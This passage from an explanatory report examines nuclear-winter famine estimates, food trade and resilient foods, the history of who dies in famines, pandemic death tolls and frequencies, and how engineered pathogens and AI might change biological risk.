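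The Los Alamos study casts real doubt on the 5 Tg case, but it is much weaker evidence about the larger wars because it covers only 15-kiloton weapons. A 100-kiloton weapon would set fire to a much larger area, and larger fires generally send smoke higher. The 150 Tg case has a different weakness, the size of the war. It requires 4,400 weapons to explode over cities without overlapping. The largest scenario the National Academies proposed for future research has 2,000 warheads, on the assumption that countries would use about half of their stockpiles. The committee also wanted future scenarios to include targets outside cities.

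### Could trade and new foods prevent the famine?

Xia's team also calculated that, in the 47 Tg case, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted no food at home and divided it equally between countries. If countries did not trade and half of the feed still went to animals, 2.5 billion people would have no food. Up to this level of soot, there could be enough food for everyone, so most famine deaths would result from how people used and distributed it.

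In the 150 Tg case, sharing food would not be enough to keep everyone alive, because the world's food supply would fall by 77%, to an average of about 650 kcal per person per day, or roughly a third of the survival intake. Ending household waste would only reduce the number of people without food from 5.34 billion to 5.08 billion.

Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024), in *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, asked whether people could close that gap. Most of the team works for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-profit that researches emergency food supplies. Using the harvest losses from Xia's 150 Tg case, they calculated what share of humanity could have at least 2,100 kcal a day in each month of a ten-year period.

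With no trade and no adaptation, the share was 15%, close to Xia's result. It rose to 29% when people wasted less food and gradually stopped using edible crops for livestock and biofuel. Saving stored food for the coldest years raised it to 37%, and giving people strict priority over animals and biofuel raised it to 51%. It reached 68% with the addition of resilient foods, such as seaweed, hardier crops, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. With trade as well, food production reached 109% of the world's needs.

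Neither trade nor resilient foods would be enough alone. With trade and every other adaptation but no resilient foods, the share was 69%. Trade would matter more with resilient foods because some countries could then produce more than they needed. Coastal countries, for example, would soon have more seaweed than their people could eat.

Rivers and colleagues present the 109% as a best case. They left out war damage, continued fighting, hoarding, economic collapse and the loss of trade in fertiliser and seeds. They also assumed very rapid construction. The seaweed farms would need about 70,000 tonnes of synthetic rope a day, some 300 times the output of 2016, and the greenhouses would cover 190 million hectares, almost the area of Mexico. The result is good evidence that physics and current technology don't make mass starvation inevitable, even in the worst case, but it doesn't show that governments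 would manage to prevent it.

Trade is probably the weakest part of the plan. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) started with 2022 trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans and reduced each country's exports in proportion to its yield loss. In the 37 Tg case, most countries lost between 50% and 100% of their food imports. In the 150 Tg case, most lost almost all of them. The 5 Tg case was much milder, although some countries still lost half of their maize imports.

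Xia's assumption of no trade is therefore close to these results for the largest war. It is too pessimistic for the smallest war, where it also most affects the estimated number of people without food.

Jehn and colleagues did not model how governments would react. A country that lost 60% of its wheat would probably stop exporting altogether to feed its own people. Rivers and colleagues note that several countries banned food exports after much smaller shocks, including the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On the other hand, the trade model did not include new trading partners, and a country with food to spare might find some. Overall, the model probably understates the disruption, because governments can ban exports in a day and new supply routes take much longer to set up.

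### Which countries would lose most

The largest harvest losses would be in the north. Countries at high latitudes have short growing seasons, so a few degrees of cooling can end farming there, while a hot country might still be warm enough to grow crops. The Northern Hemisphere would also get somewhat more soot, and it has less ocean to moderate the cold. The table shows Xia's results for eight of the countries with nuclear weapons, assuming that there is no trade and that people eat half of the grain meant for livestock. The figures compare the food available in year two with the supply in 2010, and leave out war damage.

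| Country | 5 Tg | 37 Tg | 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | −13% | −99% | −100% |
| Russia | +25% | −88% | −99% |
| China | −2% | −75% | −100% |
| United States | +71% | −60% | −99% |
| Britain | +31% | −51% | −94% |
| France | +59% | +16% | −99% |
| Pakistan | −1% | −12% | −84% |
| India | −1% | −5% | −65% |
| World | +14% | −28% | −77% |

The increases in the 5 Tg column occur because people eat grain that would have gone to animals, and because exporters such as the United States and France keep food they would have sold abroad. At 37 Tg, India loses 5% of its food and the United States loses 60%, even though India is fighting the war. India would also suffer damage from the explosions.

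Australia would probably do best among the larger countries. Without trade, wheat would supply almost half of its calories, and in the simulations its wheat harvest rose or fell only slightly. New Zealand would also lose less than most countries. Xia and colleagues expected both countries to receive many refugees from Asia and elsewhere.

Judged by harvests alone, nuclear winter would hit many rich countries harder than poor ones, but rich countries generally have more stored food and more money to buy food. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, estimates that American stocks could feed the whole population for 21 to 22 months with strict rationing, even in September, when they are lowest. Xia's assumption that all stored food is gone after the first year is too pessimistic for such a country. Its stocks would not last through ten years of cold, but they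 would give it time to find other food.

Countries that depend on imports would suffer even if their own farms did fairly well. Xia's team expected severe effects in Africa and the Middle East when the large exporters stopped selling. In Jehn and colleagues' 37 Tg case, wheat imports fell most by weight in China, Türkiye, Indonesia and Egypt, with Türkiye losing about 8 million tonnes. Canada, Russia and the United States lost most of their wheat exports, leaving Australia as the only major exporter. If Australia also stopped exporting, the world wheat trade would effectively end. Rice importers would do better, typically losing 30% to 50% of their imports, because India is the leading exporter and would stay warm enough to grow rice.

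A shock can also reach countries that never traded with the place where it began. *Impact of the Ukrainian crisis on the global food security* (2023) modelled the wheat trade, assuming that a country that loses imports first cuts its own exports to compensate. The loss passes from country to country until it reaches those with no exports left to cut. In the model, halving Ukraine's wheat exports pushed about 4.8 million more people below the minimum energy requirement. In the worst-hit countries, most of the loss came from other countries' export restrictions.

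If trade continued and food went to whoever could pay most, rich northern countries that had lost their harvests might buy it from poorer countries that still had some. Total deaths worldwide would probably fall, because fewer people would be in countries with no food at all, but hunger could rise among poor people in the exporting countries. Neither Xia's team nor Rivers's modelled prices and incomes, so the size of this effect is unknown.

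### Volcanoes and asteroids

The eruption of Laki in Iceland, which lasted eight months from June 1783, offers a partial check on the models. About a fifth of Iceland's people died in the famine that followed, but much of that famine had little to do with sunlight, because fluorine from the eruption poisoned the pastures and killed the livestock. Egypt's famine is more relevant, because it followed cooling in the north that weakened the African monsoon and lowered the Nile.

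When Tambora erupted in Indonesia in April 1815, ash destroyed crops on nearby islands, where tens of thousands of people died of hunger and disease. The following year, frost and rain ruined harvests in New England and western Europe, although the world had cooled by only about half a degree on average. New England farmers sold animals they could no longer feed, and people ate fish they had previously refused. Xia's team cites these changes as a precedent for its assumption that people would eat grain normally fed to livestock.

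Both eruptions show that modest cooling can cause famine thousands of kilometres away. Their cooling was smaller and much shorter than that expected in a nuclear winter, so they can't confirm estimates of how many people would starve in one. Volcanoes cool the Earth mainly with sulphate particles, which usually fall out of the stratosphere within a few years.

Sulphate scatters sunlight, and the scattered light reaches leaves that would otherwise be in shade, which partly makes up for the dimming. *Natural analogs for geoengineering suggest modest radiative plant gains* (2026) found that the net effect on photosynthesis could be slightly positive, although an earlier study of eruptions had concluded that the change in light reduced yields. Soot absorbs much more of the light, so plants would probably gain little or nothing from scattering after a nuclear war.

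A much larger eruption, or the impact of a large asteroid or comet, could dim sunlight as much as a nuclear war. Rivers and colleagues quote yearly odds of about 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcano and 1 in a million for a large impact, compared with a more uncertain 1 in 100 for any kind of nuclear war. A volcanic winter would probably be shorter than a nuclear winter with the same initial dimming, because soot rises higher and can prolong the cold to 10 or 15 years. An eruption would also leave most of the world's ports, factories and power stations undamaged, and would not itself put governments at war. Continued trade and emergency food production would therefore have a better chance of working.

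## Who dies first in a famine?

In past famines, most of the dead were poor, and most were young children or people past middle age. Men usually died at higher rates than women. Occupation and region also mattered, because they largely determined who could still get food when harvests failed, prices rose or governments took grain away. Estimates of famine after a nuclear war give the number of people who would have no food but don't identify them, so past famines give a better idea of who they would be.

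### What starvation does to the body

A starving body burns its fat and, increasingly, its muscle. People who die of starvation alone usually die because their heart muscle has wasted away. The best evidence on the earlier stages comes from the Minnesota Starvation Experiment of 1944 and 1945, in which Ancel Keys and colleagues underfed healthy volunteers to learn how to treat starved civilians and prisoners of war.

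*Modeling transitions in body composition* describes what happened to 32 of the 36 volunteers, all young men. They ate normally for 12 weeks, averaging about 3,500 kcal a day by the end. For the next 24 weeks they ate about half as much, 1,600 to 1,800 kcal a day, while staying physically active. They lost about a quarter of their weight, which took a man of average size from 69 kg to about 52 kg. *Fasting*, a medical guide, lists swollen limbs, hair loss, muscle loss, poor sleep and abdominal pain among the effects.

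The men also became restless, irritable and impulsive. Some went on spending sprees, reported violent urges or took dangerous risks, according to *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?*. These symptoms disappeared when the men ate properly again. Accidents and social disorder tend to increase in real famines, which presumably makes relief harder to organise.

Real starvation is often much worse than the Minnesota diet. *One Page in the History of Starvation and Refeeding* notes that some prisoners in Nazi camps lived on 400 to 800 kcal a day or less. If the world's food were shared equally in the 150 Tg nuclear winter, each person would get an amount within that range. The Minnesota diet was only slightly below the intake that Xia's team assumed people need to survive. The volunteers were tall and active, so they needed more food than most people, but some of the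 survivors in that model would probably still be thin and weak.

### Why most victims die of infections

Few famine victims live long enough to die of starvation alone. Mokyr and Ó Gráda, in *What do people die of during famines*, explain that severe hunger weakens the immune system and drives people to eat spoiled or unfamiliar food, which damages the gut. The resulting diarrhoea prevents the body from absorbing what little food there is. Hungry people also have less energy to wash, fetch water and care for children, and many spread disease when they leave home to look for food.

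In Ireland, where the potato crop failed repeatedly from 1845, people also lost their main source of vitamin C. Mokyr and Ó Gráda estimated that from 1846 to 1850, starvation caused 5% of excess deaths in Connacht, the poorest province, while dysentery and diarrhoea caused 16% and "fever" (mostly typhus, typhoid and relapsing fever) caused 24%. In more prosperous Ulster, the figures were 2%, 12% and 19%. The percentages are approximate because census-takers collected most of the reports from surviving relatives in 1851, and some families had no survivors.

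Infections aren't inevitable, however. About 800,000 people, a third of the population, died in the siege of Leningrad during the Second World War, mostly of hunger. Yet fewer people died of typhus, typhoid and dysentery in December 1941, at the height of the famine, than a year earlier, before the siege began. In *Making Famine History*, Ó Gráda (2007) attributes this mainly to strict public health measures and partly to the cold.

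The cause of death affects who dies in a famine. Typhus can spread from a starving labourer to a well-fed doctor, but starvation kills only people who cannot get food. Where public health services keep working, Ó Gráda therefore expects famines to kill fewer people, but a larger share of the dead to be poor.

### Losing the means to obtain food

In *Poverty and Famines*, Sen (1981) argued that a famine can occur even when there is enough food for everyone. In his account, people starve when they lose their "entitlement" to food, meaning their ability to get it legally, whether by growing it, buying it with wages, trading for it or receiving it from the state. A person's exchange entitlement is every combination of goods they could get in return for what they own, including their ability to work. If none of these combinations includes enough food, they will starve unless they receive charity.

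A poor harvest can reduce people's entitlements to food by raising prices. Unemployment can also reduce them, as can a boom that raises food prices by letting other people buy more.

Two people who are equally poor before a famine can have very different chances of surviving it. Sen compared a landless labourer, who works for a money wage, with a sharecropper, who also owns no land but keeps part of the crop. Suppose the harvest falls by a fifth and the price of rice rises sixfold. The sharecropper has a fifth less rice. The labourer can buy only a sixth as much as before, and may also lose the job because there is less to harvest. Barbers, rickshaw-pullers and weavers are in a similar position to the labourer.

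### The Bengal famine of 1943

Sen's main example was Bengal, then a province of British India, where a famine killed about 2.1 million people during the Second World War. Japan had conquered Burma, cutting off a small part of Bengal's rice supply. The British removed rice from coastal districts and destroyed boats so that an invading army could not use them. Rice cost about 5 rupees a maund (82 pounds) before the crisis and 30 rupees in July 1943. Other prices rose too, and someone on a fixed wage could buy only about a sixth as much rice as before.

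Sen calculated that Bengal had more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine, but fewer people could afford it. Rural labourers, fishermen and artisans fell furthest behind as prices rose, according to *Sen (1981): Poverty and Famines*, an online summary of Sen's book. Sen blamed panic buying and speculation for turning a moderate shortfall in production into a very large shortfall in the market.

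Several critics think the harvest was much worse than Sen believed. Officials had estimated the crop by eye. A fungus had also devastated rice at two research stations, though nobody knows how far it spread. Bengal had little to spare even in normal years. In *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency*, Ó Gráda calculates that a normal harvest provided less than 2,000 kcal a day for each adult man or the equivalent. A search for hoards found only about 100,000 tons in large stocks, compared with a normal annual harvest of 9 million tons. Many households may have held small stocks out of fear, but there was no sign of a hidden surplus big enough to feed the province.

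The disagreement matters for relief. In July 1943 the war cabinet in London concluded that hoarding had caused the shortage and that imports would not solve it, and it offered far less grain than India's government wanted. The economist Peter Bowbrick argues that Sen's theory is more likely to cause famines than to cure them. His warning against assuming that food must be hidden somewhere is fair, but Sen's theory does not imply that imports are useless, because Sen explicitly allowed that a fall in supply could destroy people's entitlements.

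The critics are probably right that the food supply fell more than Sen thought. Ó Gráda finds that few famines anywhere have occurred without some fall in supply. But a poor harvest alone cannot explain why fishermen starved while the authorities seized rice to feed war workers in Calcutta. Sen's account explains who died better than it proves that Bengal had enough food.

### Who died in Ireland, Bengal and China

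The table uses Ó Gráda's estimates of deaths. The figure for China is at the low end of a range that runs to 43 million.

| Famine | Excess deaths | Share of population | Worst-hit areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1846–52 | 1 million | 12% | The west |
| Bengal, 1942–44 | 2 million | 3% | The east and part of the western coast |
| China, 1959–61 | 15 million | 2% | Sichuan and Anhui |

In Ireland, the areas with the worst housing and lowest literacy lost the most people. Emigration to America saved lives by leaving fewer people to compete for food, but the poorest generally could not afford the journey. In Bengal, the western half of the province mostly suffered little, apart from a few coastal districts, some of them hit by a cyclone in October 1942. Most of the poorest peasants were Muslims, and the Muslim share of the population was highest in the badly affected east.

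China's famine depended less on market prices. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of rapid industrialisation, the state moved workers out of farming and took grain from the villages. Grain production in 1959 was 15% below its 1958 peak, but the supply left in rural areas after requisitioning was down 23%. Farmers had no right to keep the food they grew, so they could starve even after producing it.

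Sichuan and Anhui had about a sixth of China's people but almost half of the famine deaths. Across 24 provinces, Ó Gráda found that death rates rose more in poorer provinces and in those that lost more of their crops. These two factors explained about two-fifths of the variation. Much of it must therefore have had other causes, which could include differences in how local officials behaved.

### Age and sex

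Young children and people past middle age have made up most famine deaths, but death rates have risen most, proportionally, at the ages when people are normally least likely to die. If a famine raised the death rate from 150 to 300 per 1,000 among infants and from 10 to 40 per 1,000 among young adults, the rate would double for infants and quadruple for young adults, although infants would still be far more likely to die.

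Women usually survive famines better than men. *Women live longer than men even during severe famines and epidemics* (Zarulli, Barthold Jones and colleagues, 2018) examined seven populations that had suffered famine, epidemics or slavery. Women had lower death rates at almost all ages and, except in one enslaved population, a longer life expectancy. Live Science reported that life expectancy during the Irish famine fell from about 38 years for both sexes to 22.4 for women and 18.7 for men. The famine figures are how long newborns would live on average if the famine's death rates continued throughout their lives.

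Most of the gap came from infancy, when boys and girls behave much alike, so Zarulli and colleagues think biology is partly responsible. But Spears, Conley and Mazurana (2021) reviewed 25 famines in *Gender, Famine, and the Female Mortality Advantage* and found that women's advantage, where it existed, was proportionally greatest among adults in their prime. Both findings can be true because so many infants die in a famine that even a small percentage difference between boys and girls means many deaths, and each one takes decades off the total years lived.

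Adult women have more body fat than men and generally need less food, which may help them survive famines. Their advantage seems to be larger when starvation causes more of the deaths. In Ireland, women and girls accounted for 41% of reported starvation deaths but 50% of cholera deaths. Body fat may not fully explain the advantage, though, since men and women who died in the Madras famine of 1877 had similar weights.

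Women don't always survive famines better than men. Spears and colleagues cite a famine in Punjab in which women did worse, and two of three Finnish famines in which they had no advantage. *Evaluating the Effect of Sex on Mortality Risks in Medieval Ireland* notes that researchers found no female advantage in medieval London either. A lower death rate doesn't mean that women suffer less. In Bengal, desperate families sold girls and women, and the disorder at official soup kitchens kept many women and children away.

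### When the shortage is worldwide

If harvests failed across much of the world, poor people would probably lose access to food first wherever markets still distributed it. If food prices tripled, a household that had spent 60% of its income on food would need 180% of its income to keep the same diet, while one that had spent 10% would need 30%. Even if the first household spent nothing on rent, fuel or medicine, it could buy only 56% of the food it bought before. Poor households also have less room to switch to cheaper food because they often eat the cheapest staples already.

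Export bans might keep food prices down in countries with food to spare, but they would raise prices in countries that depend on imports. Something similar happened within India in 1943, when provinces could stop food from leaving and rice prices rose more in Bengal than elsewhere. Under export bans, a poor labourer's chance of survival would depend heavily on which country he or she lived in.

Rationing could distribute food by legal right instead of ability to pay, as it did in wartime Britain. But governments would need enough food to supply the rations. In 1943, Bengal's government could not apply India's official famine rules because it lacked the food they required. Governments might also favour some groups, as Bengal's did with workers in Calcutta. People missing from official records, such as undocumented migrants, could easily go without rations.

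Even people who got enough calories could become ill. In *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (2025), Asal, García Martínez and colleagues looked for the healthiest diets that people in low-income countries could buy for less than a dollar a day after a severe loss of sunlight. The diets could include resilient foods such as seaweed and bacterial protein. None met nutritional guidelines. At first, people would lack vitamins A, C, D and E, two B vitamins, calcium, zinc, iodine and selenium. Later diets would provide enough vitamins A and C, calcium and iodine, but be short of vitamins K, B6 and B12.

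Seaweed and bacterial protein contain many of these nutrients, but people probably could not eat enough of either without extensive processing. Asal and colleagues conclude that poor countries would need substantial food aid as well as trade, unless they had prepared to make such foods themselves. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Pham, García Martínez and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, was more optimistic. It found that similar foods could prevent life-threatening deficiencies if the world prepared and responded well. The main difference is that Asal's team considered what the poorest people could afford.

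### Where past famines may mislead

In a severe nuclear winter, aid and migration would save fewer lives than they have in past famines, because few countries would have food to send or be willing to accept large numbers of refugees. During the Irish famine, the country could import maize, and soup kitchens fed more than a third of its people at their peak in 1847.

Most famines have lasted only a year or two. Even very poor countries can often get through one bad harvest, and the worst famines have usually followed two in a row. Soot could reduce harvests for ten years, by which time families would have sold their animals, used up their savings and eaten their seed.

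The advantage of growing one's own food would depend on where the crops failed. In the 37 Tg case, India would keep most of its food, so an Indian sharecropper might eat fairly normally while a labourer in the same village could not afford rice. In Russia or the northern United States, a farmer whose crops failed might have neither food nor income and could be worse off than a city resident with a ration card.

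Sen observed that democracies with a free press almost never have famines, because voters and journalists force governments to act. That pressure can prevent famine only if the government can obtain food. If it can't, the pressure might still make distribution fairer, but wartime governments often restrict the press, as the British did in Bengal.

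## How many people could a pandemic kill?

Infections cause most deaths in famines, but a new disease can also kill millions of people who have plenty to eat. A pandemic is an epidemic that spreads across several continents. The number of people it kills directly depends on three things:

deaths = population × attack rate × infection fatality rate

The attack rate is the share of people who become infected, and the infection fatality rate is the share of infected people who die of the infection. With an attack rate of 30% and an infection fatality rate of 2%, a pandemic would kill about 49 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. At the same attack rate, the disease would have to kill a third of the people it infected to kill 10% of humanity.

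### Attack rates, fatality rates and full hospitals

The attack rate depends first on how easily the disease spreads. Epidemiologists measure this with the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. As more people recover and become immune, each new case infects fewer others, and eventually the epidemic shrinks. In the simplest model, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and nobody changes their behaviour. The final attack rate, A, then satisfies this equation:

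A = 1 − e^(−R₀ × A)

An R₀ of 1.2 gives an attack rate of about 31%, an R₀ of 2 gives 80%, and an R₀ of 3 gives 94%. Real attack rates are usually lower, because people avoid each other when frightened, some are already immune, and a vaccine may arrive in time. But over several years, a virus that keeps changing can infect the same people more than once, as the COVID-19 virus did.

The infection fatality rate depends on the pathogen, on people's age, health and immunity, and on their treatment. When doctors miss mild infections, it is lower than the case fatality rate, which is the share of diagnosed patients who die. If they diagnosed a quarter of infections but recorded every death, a disease that killed 2% of the people it infected would appear to kill 8%.

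Overloaded hospitals can raise the fatality rate considerably. Suppose 5% of infected people need hospital care, and 20% of those people die with it and 60% without it. The infection fatality rate is then 1% if hospitals can treat all of them and 2% if they can treat only half. Slowing an epidemic can therefore save lives even if the same number of people eventually become infected. Full hospitals also turn away people with other illnesses, whose deaths this calculation leaves out.

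### The worst pandemics so far

The table compares four pandemics. The shares for the first two are based on the population at the time, and the share for HIV is based on today's population.

| Pandemic | Estimated deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–53 | 25–50 million in Europe, perhaps up to 200 million in all | 6–45% |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 17–100 million | 0.9–5.4% |
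| HIV, since about 1980 | 38–53 million | 0.5–0.7% |
| COVID-19, since 2020 | 17–35 million | 0.2–0.5% |

The Black Death figures are the least reliable. Historians have tax and church records for parts of Europe but much less evidence for Asia, and the world's population at the time, perhaps 440 million, is itself an estimate.

The range of estimates for the 1918 death toll, taken from the American magazine Reason, is still very wide after a century. A pandemic that killed the same share of people today would cause between about 75 million and 440 million deaths. Antibiotics would prevent some of them, since many victims in 1918 died of bacterial pneumonia after the flu had damaged their lungs, but today's population is older.

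HIV combines a very high fatality rate with a low attack rate. Without treatment, it kills nearly everyone it infects, but it spreads mainly through sex, blood and childbirth and has infected about 90 million people in more than 40 years. The UN's AIDS agency estimates that about 44 million had died by the end of 2024.

A disease can kill a far larger share of a population that has no immunity to it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas after Europeans arrived. These epidemics involved several diseases over more than a century, and conquest and forced labour probably added to the toll. The estimate is still a good reason not to treat the death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic as an upper limit.

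### Why estimates for COVID-19 differ by millions

Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023. The real toll was much higher, and the best-known estimates come from WHO, *The Economist* and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), which leads the Global Burden of Disease study.

WHO first estimated 14.9 million excess deaths linked to COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021 (range 13.3 to 16.6 million), according to Global Issues' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* (2022). WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* puts the total at 22.1 million, mainly because it also covers 2022 and 2023.

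IHME first estimated 18.2 million excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021, Medical Xpress (2022) reported. It later lowered this to 15.9 million in *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* gives IHME's latest figure, 18.0 million for 2020 to 2023, but this counts only deaths from COVID-19 itself. By April 2024 *The Economist* estimated between 18.5 and 35.2 million excess deaths, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The true Covid death toll* (2024).

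The latest WHO and IHME totals differ by about 4 million, but neither has the higher figure in every year. WHO's figures for 2020 and 2022 in this table are approximate because they are calculated from its totals and percentages.

| Year | WHO: excess deaths | IHME: deaths from COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.6 million | 5.5 million |
| 2021 | 10.4 million | 9.4 million |
| 2022 | 4.8 million | 2.4 million |
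| 2023 | 3.3 million | 0.8 million |

In 2020, a fall in deaths from other causes, such as flu, may have kept excess deaths below COVID-19 deaths. The gap in 2022 and 2023 is harder to explain. According to Down To Earth's *COVID-19* (2026), WHO thinks reported deaths fell so far behind excess deaths after 2022 mostly because countries stopped testing. But IHME's figures are meant to include undiagnosed cases, so the lack of testing explains little of the difference between the two estimates.

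The baseline could explain more of it. Setting expected deaths 1% too low would add about 600,000 deaths a year to the excess estimate, or 2.4 million over four years. Projections based on trends before 2020 also become less reliable each year.

IHME's first estimate was probably too high because of its baselines. *Comparative impact assessment of COVID-19 policy interventions in five South Asian countries* reports that the baselines for Japan and Italy implied death rates would have fallen without COVID-19, contrary to past trends. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* (2026) compared four sets of estimates for ten countries and found that IHME's were the highest in nine. It also cites a critique of IHME's figures for Denmark, which were up to ten times higher than the other estimates. IHME later revised its total for 2020 and 2021 to within about a million deaths of WHO's first estimate.

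Estimates also differ because many countries have incomplete death records. *An Ecological Study on the Mortality Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2026) found that excess death figures based on registry data existed for only 97 of 174 countries, which did not include India, China or Indonesia. Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues (2022) used a statistical model to fill such gaps in *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*. *The Economist* used machine learning and more than 100 indicators in *The pandemic's true death toll*. Most of its model's training data came from rich and middle-income countries, so its estimates for poor countries may be wrong.

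India and China account for much of the uncertainty. *The Economist* estimated 2.8 to 10 million excess deaths in India and 430,000 to 4.9 million in China. IHME puts COVID-19 deaths in India at 2.9 to 3.3 million, a range that seems too narrow for a country with such incomplete records.

*Global Estimates of COVID‐19 Morbidity and Mortality* modelled infections and produced a lower estimate, 11.3 million deaths (range 7.8 to 17.4 million). But its figure for the Americas was well below the deaths countries there had reported. Since excess deaths in the United States exceeded reported COVID-19 deaths, the estimate for the Americas was probably too low.

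University of Hong Kong researchers studied 34 countries and found that people who would have died soon anyway accounted for only a small share of the losses from COVID-19, according to Bloomberg's *Covid Left Lasting Rise in Deaths in Rich Countries, Study Shows* (2026). Some people have argued that they made up most of the deaths.

Most of this evidence is consistent with about 20 million deaths by the end of 2023, though the true number could easily be several million higher or lower.

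### How often large pandemics occur

Researchers can estimate the chance of another large pandemic from how often epidemics of different sizes have occurred. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues collected records of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. For the 182 whose duration and number of deaths were both known, they calculated intensity, meaning deaths per year divided by the world's population.

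Among the more intense epidemics, those ten times as intense were only about five times rarer. With a pattern like this, a few extreme events account for most of the expected deaths, and a century without such an event is weak evidence about the risk in the next.

Marani and colleagues combined this pattern with the number of epidemics from 2000 to 2019. They estimated that an epidemic at least as intense as the 1918 influenza would now occur once every 400 years on average, with a range of 332 to 489. Around 1918 the interval was 91 years, because new epidemics were more frequent then. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, the interval would fall to 127 years.

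The paper estimates that epidemics as intense as COVID-19 occur every 59 years on average, which implies an 82% chance of at least one in a century. Its summary gives a 38% lifetime chance of a much worse epidemic, with eight times as many deaths per year. The researchers thought COVID-19 might have killed people at roughly that rate without lockdowns and other measures.

The 59-year interval is probably too short because Marani and colleagues used reported deaths, about 2.5 million a year. WHO's latest estimate works out at about 5.5 million a year, and on the same curve a pandemic that intense would occur roughly once a century.

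Nita Madhav and colleagues estimated a higher risk in a 2023 study for the Center for Global Development, an American think tank. They simulated large numbers of outbreaks on a computer instead of fitting a curve to past ones, and put the chance of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at 2.5% to 3.3% a year. That is one every 30 to 40 years on average, or about a 50% chance of one in the next 25 years.

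The historical method is weakest for the largest pandemics. At a conference in 2021, Marani and colleagues reported that a pandemic killing most of humanity would occur at least once every 12,000 years on average. This figure is not in the published paper, and it depends on extending the curve far beyond the 1918 pandemic, the most intense event in the data. The team also left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, and those that were still active, such as HIV. Its curve therefore describes epidemics without much modern medicine, and somewhat overstates the risk from a disease for which people could quickly develop a vaccine.

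### Engineered pathogens

Historical data are of little use for estimating the risk from pathogens that people have deliberately made more dangerous, so most estimates come from expert judgement. About 170 people made forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Half were superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions, and half were specialists. They forecast alone, debated in groups and then revised their answers.

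*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) gives the median forecasts for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years.

| Pathogen | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
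| Not engineered | Specialists | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

For an engineered pathogen that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the forecasts were 0.85% from superforecasters and 4% from specialists.

The forecasts for natural pathogens are much lower than Marani and colleagues' results suggest. If an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza occurs once every 400 years on average, the chance of one between 2022 and 2100 is about 18%. By their figures, the 1918 influenza killed about 1.7% of humanity, well above the tournament's threshold. The forecasters may have expected modern medicine to prevent many of the deaths in a similar epidemic.

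Clancy considers the tournament's forecasts the best available but leans towards those of the superforecasters. Their record on short-term questions is a reason to take them seriously, though it does not show that they can forecast events 80 years away. Specialists know more about the biology, but people who already worry about pandemics may be more likely to become specialists.

Estimates of the chance of an engineered pathogen causing human extinction differ even more. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite one assessment of "extremely low" and Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 this century. They think extinction would be more plausible if several pathogens or other disasters struck together. One scenario they describe begins with a pandemic that disrupts food, water, power and policing, so many deaths would be indirect.

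In 2024 a group of leading scientists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria". Nobody has made these synthetic organisms, but human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to stop them.

### How AI could change the risk

According to a 2014 book that Clancy cites, past attempts to make biological weapons have often failed more because those involved lacked research skills than because they could not get materials. AI could weaken this barrier by giving novices expert advice. How much it would help depends partly on how far laboratory work relies on practical knowledge that people learn by doing and rarely write down.

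The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international panel of experts, found that several AI companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because the companies could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The report also found that it was hard to judge how much the remaining practical obstacles would hold people back.

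In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters about a smaller event, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the chance at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but tests in 2025 suggested a model already had. The specialists thought safeguards on AI models, together with checks on orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back to about 0.4%.

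## Why do pandemics kill more people in some groups than in others?

Pandemics kill more people in some groups because more of their members catch the disease, are older or already ill, or cannot get a vaccine or good treatment. These disadvantages do not always occur together. Poor countries usually have weaker hospitals than rich ones but much younger populations, which gave them a good deal of protection against COVID-19. Within countries, poorer people generally died of COVID-19 at higher rates, though not everywhere and not in every year.

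### Why middle-income countries lost the most people

*Mortality risk during the COVID-19 pandemic is shaped by human development* (Nenoff, Habershon and colleagues, 2026) compared excess mortality in 174 countries, using WHO estimates for 2020 and 2021. Excess mortality was highest in upper-middle-income countries, a World Bank group that then included Brazil and Russia, and lower in both the poorest and the richest countries. Peru, also in this group, had about twice as many deaths as expected in 2021, and the researchers left it out of their model as an extreme outlier.

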